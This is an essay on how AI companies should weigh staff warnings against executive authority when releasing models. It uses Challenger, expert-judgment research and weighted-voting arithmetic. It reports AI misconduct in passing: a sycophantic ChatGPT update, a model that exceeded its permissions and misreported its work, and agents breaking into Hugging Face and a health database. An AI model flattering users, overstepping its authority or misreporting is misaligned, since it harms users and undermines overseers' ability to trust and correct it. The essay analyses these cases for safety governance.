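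An engineer can learn little about rare events even from a long record. Suppose one engineer thinks each release carries a 5% chance of disaster and another thinks it is 1%. The company makes 20 releases, which may take years, and none causes a disaster. The probability of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if the first engineer is right, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if the second is. The record therefore favours the second engineer's estimate by only a little more than two to one.

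Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had a knack for predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. AI companies have the opposite problem. If the executives hold back the agent because of the engineer's warning, nobody will see the accident she predicted, and she may look overcautious even if she was right. Smaller incidents, like the attack on Hugging Face, provide some feedback, but people can disagree about how much we can learn from a break-in about something far worse.

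Confidence doesn't help us tell good intuitions from bad ones. Kahneman and Klein found that people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. They also think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts but much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and it is hard for them or anyone watching to tell where their skill ends.

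Experts can be good at noticing that something doesn't fit, even when they can't tell what will follow from it. An engineer who says an AI agent is behaving strangely is judging a pattern she has seen many times. If she says the agent will cause a disaster, or that it will be fine, she is predicting something she has never seen. Her unease about the agent's behaviour therefore deserves more trust than her forecast, whether pessimistic or optimistic.

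### What AI experts know about safety research

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether machine-learning experts know the main ideas of AI safety research, as one would expect if building models taught people about their dangers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom were recruited through a fellowship programme.

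Field asked participants how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Finally, each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

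63% had never heard of the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. It means that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because those subgoals help with almost anything. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a hospital's computers running can't do so once somebody has turned it off. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems that have become more capable than the people checking them. For example, an engineer who can't read a million lines of code that an agent wrote overnight might have a second AI system look for faults and show her the worst.

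Respondents who knew these terms worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be mere tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew the latter term were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

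Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. That is possible, since people who learn a good argument often change their minds. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so they would know the terms even if the arguments were bad, just as people who believe in astrology tend to know more about it. The safety researchers may also account for part of the correlation, because they know the vocabulary and have chosen to work on the problem. The reading exercise comes closest to separating these explanations, and the texts hardly changed anyone's views, but this is weak evidence because each text was short and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

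People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew that term. And 43% were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the standard textbook description of what much machine learning does, but that doesn't mean they couldn't train a model.

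The differences between groups are a bigger problem for the argument for deference. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 to 5. Industry respondents, the people most likely to be building AI products, averaged 3.57. Academics averaged 3.27, and safety researchers, who study how AI might fail, averaged 1.57. The exact averages are unreliable because the survey had at most about 18 respondents from industry and 10 from safety research. But if the two groups really do disagree like this, a company told to "defer to the technical staff" still won't know which group to follow.

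### How AI experts' forecasts have turned out

Forecasts are the one part of expert judgment that anyone can score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, recruited 169 people for a forecasting tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated how fast AI would progress.

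So the experts' knowledge helped, but general forecasting skill helped about as much. This counts against the second premise, which implies that experts should have had the advantage.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel that answers new questions every month. In late 2025 it asked for predictions about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded in 2026 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reason for caution, given in a reader's comment below the post, is that the test had only 15 problems. Several earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The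 best single score therefore rose from one to five, but the number of problems solved by at least one AI system rose only from three to five.

According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, however, the combined forecast in a similar survey for 2025 was about right on AI test scores, though too low on companies' revenue. The experts on the institute's panel also disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. According to a machine-written summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy experts differed little as groups. If that is accurate, knowing how AI systems work made less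 difference to these forecasts than one might expect.

All of these results concern what AI systems can do, and nobody has a comparable record for how much harm they cause. Faster progress could bring dangers forward, but it could also improve defences. The safest lesson is that when experts say a model won't be able to do something for years, decision-makers should allow for it happening sooner. OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it underestimated its own model that broke into Hugging Face. The larger questions will take much longer to score. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a question about AI's effect on human society by 2040.

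### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether good test results outweighed some testers' unease about an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI, the automated tests generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. But some expert testers, experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new version, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

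OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them. It considered whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and decided to launch it. The company doesn't say who decided. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and that users were more likely to return daily to this version than to the other candidates.

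The release finished on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses, and by Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's more serious concern was that the new version could also validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an OpenAI statement from the same week, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

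OpenAI had some reason to trust the measurements. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgment with simple formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in only 8, with no real difference in the other 65. But a formula needs the right variables and a reliable measure of success, and OpenAI had neither. It trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used such ratings to help judge it. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training will produce more of it and the A/B test will count it as an improvement. The testers provided a check that didn't depend on those ratings.

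They were also well placed to develop the kind of intuition that Kahneman and Klein trust, because they had worked with many versions of the same chatbot and could quickly find out what users thought of each release. Collins and Evans suggest that critics may judge art better than artists do, because art exists for people to experience. The same may be true of a chatbot's personality. The people who noticed the problem had spent their time talking to the model, and it didn't matter much whether they could have trained it.

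OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and let some users try certain updates early. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or a tester's impression. OpenAI made these promises a week after an embarrassing failure, and we can't tell from its account how well it has kept them.

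Accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports. But if the employees are right, the testers had specifically identified the danger and lacked only a way to measure it. OpenAI could have measured it, because its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

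The case shows that experts' unease can point to a problem that every measurement missed, but not how often this happens. We know about this update because it went wrong, and developers don't usually publicize cases where testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine. According to a commentary in the newsletter Interconnects, models that feel odd are common in AI development, it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with them, and relying on such impressions "feels risky".

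Suppose a company ships 20 updates, 2 of which turn out badly, and its testers felt uneasy about both. If they also felt uneasy about 9 of the 18 good ones, only 2 of their 11 warnings were right, so an update that worried them had an 18% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for updates overall. If they felt uneasy about just 1 of the good ones, that chance was 67%. The GPT-4o story fits both possibilities equally well. To tell which is true, OpenAI would have to record the testers' impressions before every launch and count how many were right.

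Testers also miss things. Altman said the version that OpenAI restored was too flattering as well, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no objection from the testers before its release. Millions of users noticed the withdrawn update's fault in a weekend, and the company could undo it in about a day, so the case is weak evidence of how well experts would sense a rare and irreversible fault.

A company can investigate unease before deciding whether to act on it. The researchers who studied the nurses asked them about particular babies until they had identified the hidden cues. OpenAI could have asked its testers which conversations had felt wrong and then searched for more like them. A few days of this would have been much less disruptive than having to reverse the launch.

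### Should better judges count for more?

The third premise is mostly common sense when applied to evidence. A better judge's opinion should generally carry more weight, though working out how much more takes arithmetic and a track record. That doesn't mean she should have more votes, especially if she and her colleagues share interests or values that other people don't.

The bigger difficulty is that "is this agent safe?" combines several questions, and the best judge of one may be a poor judge of another. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent will shut down a hospital's computers within a year. She guesses that a shutdown would have a 5% chance of killing a patient, so she puts the overall risk at 20% × 5%, or 1%. The hospital's emergency planner knows little about AI and puts the chance of a shutdown at 2%. But he has been through one, and he thinks the chance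 that somebody would die is 50%, so his estimate of the overall risk is also 1%.

Both of them estimate 1%, so a chief executive who deferred to either one, or averaged their answers, would settle on 1%. If he instead takes each person's figure for the part that person understands, he gets 20% × 50%, or 10%. He can do this only if he asks for the two figures separately. The engineer may not volunteer hers, because she has no reason to suspect that her guess about hospitals is ten times too low.

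## What seniority adds and how it silences concerns

Somebody has to ask the engineer and the emergency planner for their separate figures and combine them. In most companies senior managers do this because they receive reports from every team, and that is a good reason to leave the decision with them.

Executives also have to consider the harm that waiting could cause. Suppose the agent would repair security flaws that hospitals now leave open for months. If the company holds it back until spring, criminals will break into some hospitals that it would have protected. The patients there matter as much as the ones the engineer is worried about, but nobody on her team is responsible for considering them.

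Executives are also accountable for the result. A board can dismiss them and a court can make them explain their decisions, which gives them a reason to be careful that a staff vote would not provide. But managers who expect to testify one day may prefer that worrying results never reach them in writing.

Managers also have to deal with a large number of warnings. NASA's space shuttle had about 60,000 parts, and the agency rated each by how bad its failure would be. According to Vaughan's *Theorizing disaster* (2004), a sociologist's account of her research on the agency, more than 700 were in the same category as the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. A memo saying that one of these parts could cause a "catastrophe" was therefore using the official term for that category. A manager who stopped a launch every time he read the word could never have launched the shuttle. Someone has to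 pick out the warnings that are more serious than usual, and how many false alarms to accept for each real one depends on the track records of the people who raise them.

The shuttle is also the best-known case of managers picking wrongly.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two boosters had let hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from the people who had argued about those seals the night before the launch.

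Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. On the afternoon of 27 January its engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), a year before. When engineers took that booster apart, they found jet-black grease between the two rings of a joint, which showed that hot gas had got past the first ring. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to close the gap in time. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

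That evening the engineers presented their charts by telephone to NASA officials in Florida and Alabama. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with the seals colder than 53°F. NASA's side pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so perhaps temperature wasn't the cause. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said they might have to wait until April under such a rule.

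Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they would have to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot again. Both men gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers conferred, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

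When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly had already made his case in full, without success. He was angry and felt defeated, but he told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

The burden of proof that night mattered more than the managers' manners. A contractor normally had to show NASA that its rocket was ready, but this time the engineers ended up trying to prove that it would fail. Lund said he realised this only days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

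Little of the argument went any higher than Marshall. A deputy there had suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, but the deputy's boss decided against it. Mulloy did telephone Aldrich late that night. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but Mulloy didn't mention the two-hour dispute about the seals because he thought his own level of management had resolved it. Four top officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, told the Commission they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. He said this in hindsight, but it fits the rules he worked under.

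So the senior people, whose authority is supposed to be justified by their broader view, had less information than the people below them. This can happen without anyone lying. If a warning passes through three levels of management, and each level passes it on intact 80% of the time, it reaches the top intact about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's displeasure had made much difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering. They may be telling the truth about how it felt. A manager can sincerely find the case for launching more persuasive because the customer wants to launch, and he is unlikely to notice this influence.

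Money also affected which problems got attention. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more of each day on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster at sea, while the worn seals "didn't have serious economic consequences".

The engineers could have made a stronger case. An hour with the flight records might have helped Boisjoly more than another photograph. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says that the engineers lacked the data to persuade the managers. That is true of the charts they showed, but the Commission later counted all the earlier flights, including those with no damage. Heat had damaged the rings on 3 of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 of the colder flights. The telephone debate had focused on two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, and temperature does look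 irrelevant from those two alone.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Their answers, reported in his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

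The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of those flights killed their crews. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million. The record therefore strongly favors the 1 in 100 estimate, though few disagreements between staff and management are ever settled this clearly.

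Feynman wasn't sure the managers believed their own number. He wrote that they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for the public or for themselves. They had argued that a vehicle with people on board must have a chance of success very close to 1, and he asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

His figures for the main engines alone are less well known and complicate the contrast. Engineers at Marshall put the chance that the engines would cause a failure at 1 in 300. The managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000, more than 300 times lower. But engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. So even among engineers, the builders' estimate was at least 100 times lower than the outsider's.

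The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, so the builders may not have been fooling themselves. We would expect that record if the risk per flight were 1 in 10,000, but even at 1 in 300 there was about a 64% chance of it. The record counts somewhat against the outsider. The most worried person was right about the boosters and probably too pessimistic about the engines.

### The engineers had accepted the damage too

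Diane Vaughan spent years studying archives of over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and decided that the Challenger launch was a mistake rather than organisational misconduct. She had expected to find misconduct, and had started out believing something like the obvious moral of the disaster, that engineers knew the truth, managers overruled them, and companies should therefore listen to their engineers.

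The history of the seals changed Vaughan's mind. NASA had found eroded O-rings on flight after flight. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and recorded that conclusion. When the next shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting slightly more risk. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers took part in it together, and the engineers who drew up the risk assessments later opposed the January 1986 launch. Boisjoly himself had earlier agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

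Vaughan also found that, of the fifteen working engineers in the telephone conference, the Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favoured it. This is consistent with Boisjoly's account that nobody in the room in Utah spoke up for launching, and that some colleagues had since said they would have supported it. The engineers were divided, and an official who had polled all fifteen might well have launched.

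NASA's managers did not always put the schedule first. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay for another launch. NASA had also postponed the Challenger launch three times and the flight before it seven times.

Feynman and Vaughan describe this differently. Feynman compared flying again because the last flight survived to playing Russian roulette, and he was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle and traced them to a procedure NASA had written before the first launch, which required engineers to judge every risk that remained after they had done what they could. She is right that the phrase was not a sign of recklessness, but Feynman's objection still holds, because a group can follow a procedure faithfully and reason badly.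 That night, Thiokol's managers were reassured by tests in which a ring still sealed after three times as much material had been cut from it as any flight had worn away. Feynman argued that if a new bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed rather than shown a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

On Vaughan's account, giving the engineers more power would have helped in January 1986, when some of them changed their minds, but not in 1984, when they thought the seals were safe enough. That change was itself evidence. Boisjoly had gone along with many launches despite the damage, so a manager should have given his refusal to go along with this one much more weight than his earlier approvals. In the invented case, the chief executive could usefully ask whether the engineer has cleared other agents that bypassed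 restrictions, and what was different about this one. If the last three models did the same thing in 1% of their runs and no customer suffered, the engineer's whole team may have stopped noticing.

In *System Effects*, a later essay on NASA's two shuttle disasters, Vaughan criticises the Rogers Commission for leaving out how managers' power over engineers stifled what the engineers said. One engineer told investigators in 1986 that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". The reviews that might have caught the problem also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. Engineers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packets of charts, but by the top level the case for flying had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the doubtful data.

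When she sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He has a point, because attributing the decision to culture and structure makes it hard to account for the two men who stood up and argued against it while others kept quiet.

Seventeen years later, despite having reformed itself, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had struck earlier shuttles too, and engineers and managers had again come to regard the damage as normal.

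### Does rank keep people quiet?

Judging how often rank silences people requires records of many cases, and aviation has better records than most fields. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to notice or challenge a mistake. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. This is what we would expect if first officers are more hesitant to correct captains than captains are to correct them. It doesn't prove that, because captains may keep the most difficult flights for themselves and the Board studied only flights that ended in accidents.

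Experiments can separate the effect of rank from the effect of a problem's difficulty. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man telephone 22 hospital nurses on their wards, claim to be a doctor they had never met, and order 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label on the bottle gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade nurses to take such orders by telephone. Twenty-one nurses set off to give the drug, which was actually a harmless sugar pill, before an observer stopped them. But when the researchers described the situation to other nurses, nearly all said they would refuse.

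Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a version in which the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. This time only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. So a doctor's authority was strongest over people who lacked the knowledge to judge his order and had nobody to check it with. That is encouraging for the engineer, who knows the agent and has a team around her, but less so for a new employee who has noticed something odd in a system everybody else seems happy with.

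The senior person's behaviour makes a large difference too. In a 2014 trial, Maria Salazar and her colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged questions. The surgeon then made a planned mistake. Of the students he had encouraged, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the others. The surgeon's rank was the same in both groups. An executive who wants to hear bad news can therefore help a good deal simply by encouraging questions. However, medical students who will never see the surgeon again have less to lose than an employee whose bonus depends on the executive.

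None of this shows that a flat organisation would be safer overall. The best evidence on both sides comes from mountaineering. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams*, examined records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries whose people put more value on hierarchy got more climbers to the summit, but also had more climbers die. The researchers think hierarchy helps a team coordinate but also discourages junior members from mentioning that the weather is turning or that someone is ill.

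Two checks supported this explanation. In a separate study, experienced climbers from 27 countries expected a hierarchical team to coordinate better and share less information. The link with summits and deaths also appeared only among groups, not among solo climbers, who have no leader to defer to, which makes it harder to argue that people from hierarchical countries are simply bolder. But the study compares countries instead of assigning leaders at random, and nobody measured what the climbers on these expeditions said to each other. A country's values are also only a rough guide to how one team behaves.

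If the explanation is right, hierarchy is most useful once a group has settled on a good plan and most dangerous while the group is still judging whether the plan is good. An AI company has reason to want a clear chain of command when 200 people must ship a product on the same day, but having one is a bad idea during the week when the company decides whether to ship.

### Letting the decision move to whoever knows most

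Some organisations try to switch between deferring to rank and deferring to expertise. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe the habits of "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. The classic examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. One habit is "deference to expertise". People normally follow the chain of command, but when trouble starts, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. Authority returns to the chain of command afterwards.

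On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations if he sees a danger, without asking an officer first. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the USS Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent all its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman's commanders praised him at a ceremony. Because he had caused the problem himself and disrupted the work of thousands of people, everyone else on board learned from the ceremony that they could safely report their own mistakes.

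Deference to expertise differs from giving experts a permanent vote. Nobody on the carrier thinks the seaman should help to plan the voyage.

The evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The researchers picked organisations that already seemed reliable and looked for what they had in common, but didn't compare them with similar organisations that had failed. Carriers have enormous budgets and constant training, which may explain their record just as well. The American nuclear weapons command had never had an accidental detonation and looked like a model of reliability, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that it had come through a series of frightening near misses, so some of its apparent reliability may have been luck.

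Delaying a release also differs from closing a flight deck. Everyone on a carrier agrees that a loose tool is dangerous, and the pilots can land elsewhere for an hour. People at an AI company may disagree about whether there is a problem at all, and a delay can last months. They also disagree about who knows most, as the gap between industry staff and safety researchers showed.

Challenger also suggests that deferring to an expert organization can leave out the experts within it. NASA's Hardy said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Once Thiokol's four managers had changed the company's official position, NASA had its expert approval, and the views of the engineers who knew the seals best no longer counted. A rule that gives the decision to "the safety team" would have the same weakness if the head of the team could settle its view alone.

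### OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

The best-known complaints about rank at an AI company concern OpenAI's release of its GPT-4o model in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the model's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Employees said OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one told the paper. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed".

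The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether a week of testing was enough. It could have been, but planning the launch party before testing is finished makes it harder for testers to report a problem, and this is a concern even if they find none. As on the night before the Challenger launch, somebody would have had to show why the launch should not go ahead.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the launch. He had co-led a team that worked on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and the company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to 2023. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more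 to do.

Leike had a senior post, a large team and direct access to the company's leaders, but by his own account he still lost the argument. This is only his side of it, researchers in every field think they deserve more resources, and he soon joined Anthropic. Still, people seldom give up a position like that over a minor disagreement, and Altman did not dispute the substance of his account.

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers flagged problems in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, to carry out complex tasks with less human help. In testing, the model sometimes went beyond its permissions, tried to use outside tools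 when that was risky, and did not always report accurately what it had done.

These are nearly the same faults the engineer found in the invented case, and here the executives held the agent back. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, where it would presumably have liked to show a new model.

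After the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. It kept that promise here, despite the real downside. But this case was an easier test of its leaders than the 2025 update, because the researchers had measurements, whereas the 2025 testers had only a feeling that something was off. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the reports do not name. The warning also had few layers of management to pass through, since the head of safety systems is both a technical leader and a senior manager.

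The timing also made caution easier. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and another of its models had got into an Australian health database. Another accident would have been very costly for the company, so an executive who cared only about its finances might have made the same choice. It is harder to say whether its leaders would have shelved the model if those incidents hadn't happened. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say that it punished them for speaking up. The company denies this, but it could have both punished them and made the Astra decision.

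Free Press Journal calls Astra a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. At least, the public rarely hears of one. If an engineer raises a concern and her manager gives her another week of tests, or quietly drops a feature, no newspaper reports it. If he ignores her, she may resign and say why, or talk to a reporter after something has gone wrong. The public record therefore makes executives look less responsive to concerns than they are. An outsider would need a count of all the concerns staff had raised, including those that had no result, to work out how often leaders listen.

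## How weights can be calculated from track records

A count of past concerns would also show how often the people who raised them were right. A company could use that record to calculate how much weight to give each person's judgment, though the calculation depends on assumptions that will rarely hold at an AI developer.

The oldest result, from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, is about equally reliable judges choosing between two answers, such as guilty and innocent. If each judge is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Three people who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 78% of the time, and five do so 84% of the time. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains the theorem in detail.

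When people are usually wrong, the same arithmetic makes their majority vote even less accurate than they are individually. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if they are each right 40% of the time, it is right about 2% of the time.

### Weights for judges of unequal accuracy

Most groups contain better and worse judges, and such a group should hold a weighted vote. Each person's weight should be ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that person's chance of being right and ln is the natural logarithm. Nitzan and Paroush derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman give the same rule in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). One of Nitzan and Paroush's examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and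 personnel departments, who share a goal but may not be equally good at seeing how to reach it.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If someone who is right 80% of the time calls an agent unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or four. Each further opinion multiplies the odds again, up or down. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the company can add the weights on each side and compare the totals. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the company would do better to believe the opposite.

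Shapley and Grofman illustrate the gain from weighting votes with five judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. If one of the two best judges decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote does worse, at 87.7%. Under the best weighting, the two best judges decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The group is then right 92.7% of the time, so the weaker judges are worth including.

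A person's weight depends only on her own accuracy, but her power over the group's decision also depends on who else is in the group. If three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to let the third decide everything, because her weight exceeds the other two weights combined. If the first person improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, even though the third person's accuracy hasn't changed.

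All this assumes that people's errors are independent, that the company knows how accurate each person is, that the two answers are equally likely before anyone speaks, and that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. None of these assumptions holds in the invented case, but starting with all four makes it easier to see how each one affects the result.

### The engineer against the other four

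Suppose, again with invented figures, that the engineer has been right about 80% of past agents, the outside evaluator about 70% and each of the three executives about 60%. The engineer's weight is then 1.386, the evaluator's is 0.847 and each executive's is 0.405. The executives' weights add up to 1.216, so the engineer outweighs the three of them combined. Adding the evaluator's weight brings their total to about 2.06, which is more than the engineer's, so the weighted vote favours release, as the head count did.

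This result depends on the engineer's record. If she had been right only 70% of the time, her weight would be 0.847 and the executives could outvote her without the evaluator's help.

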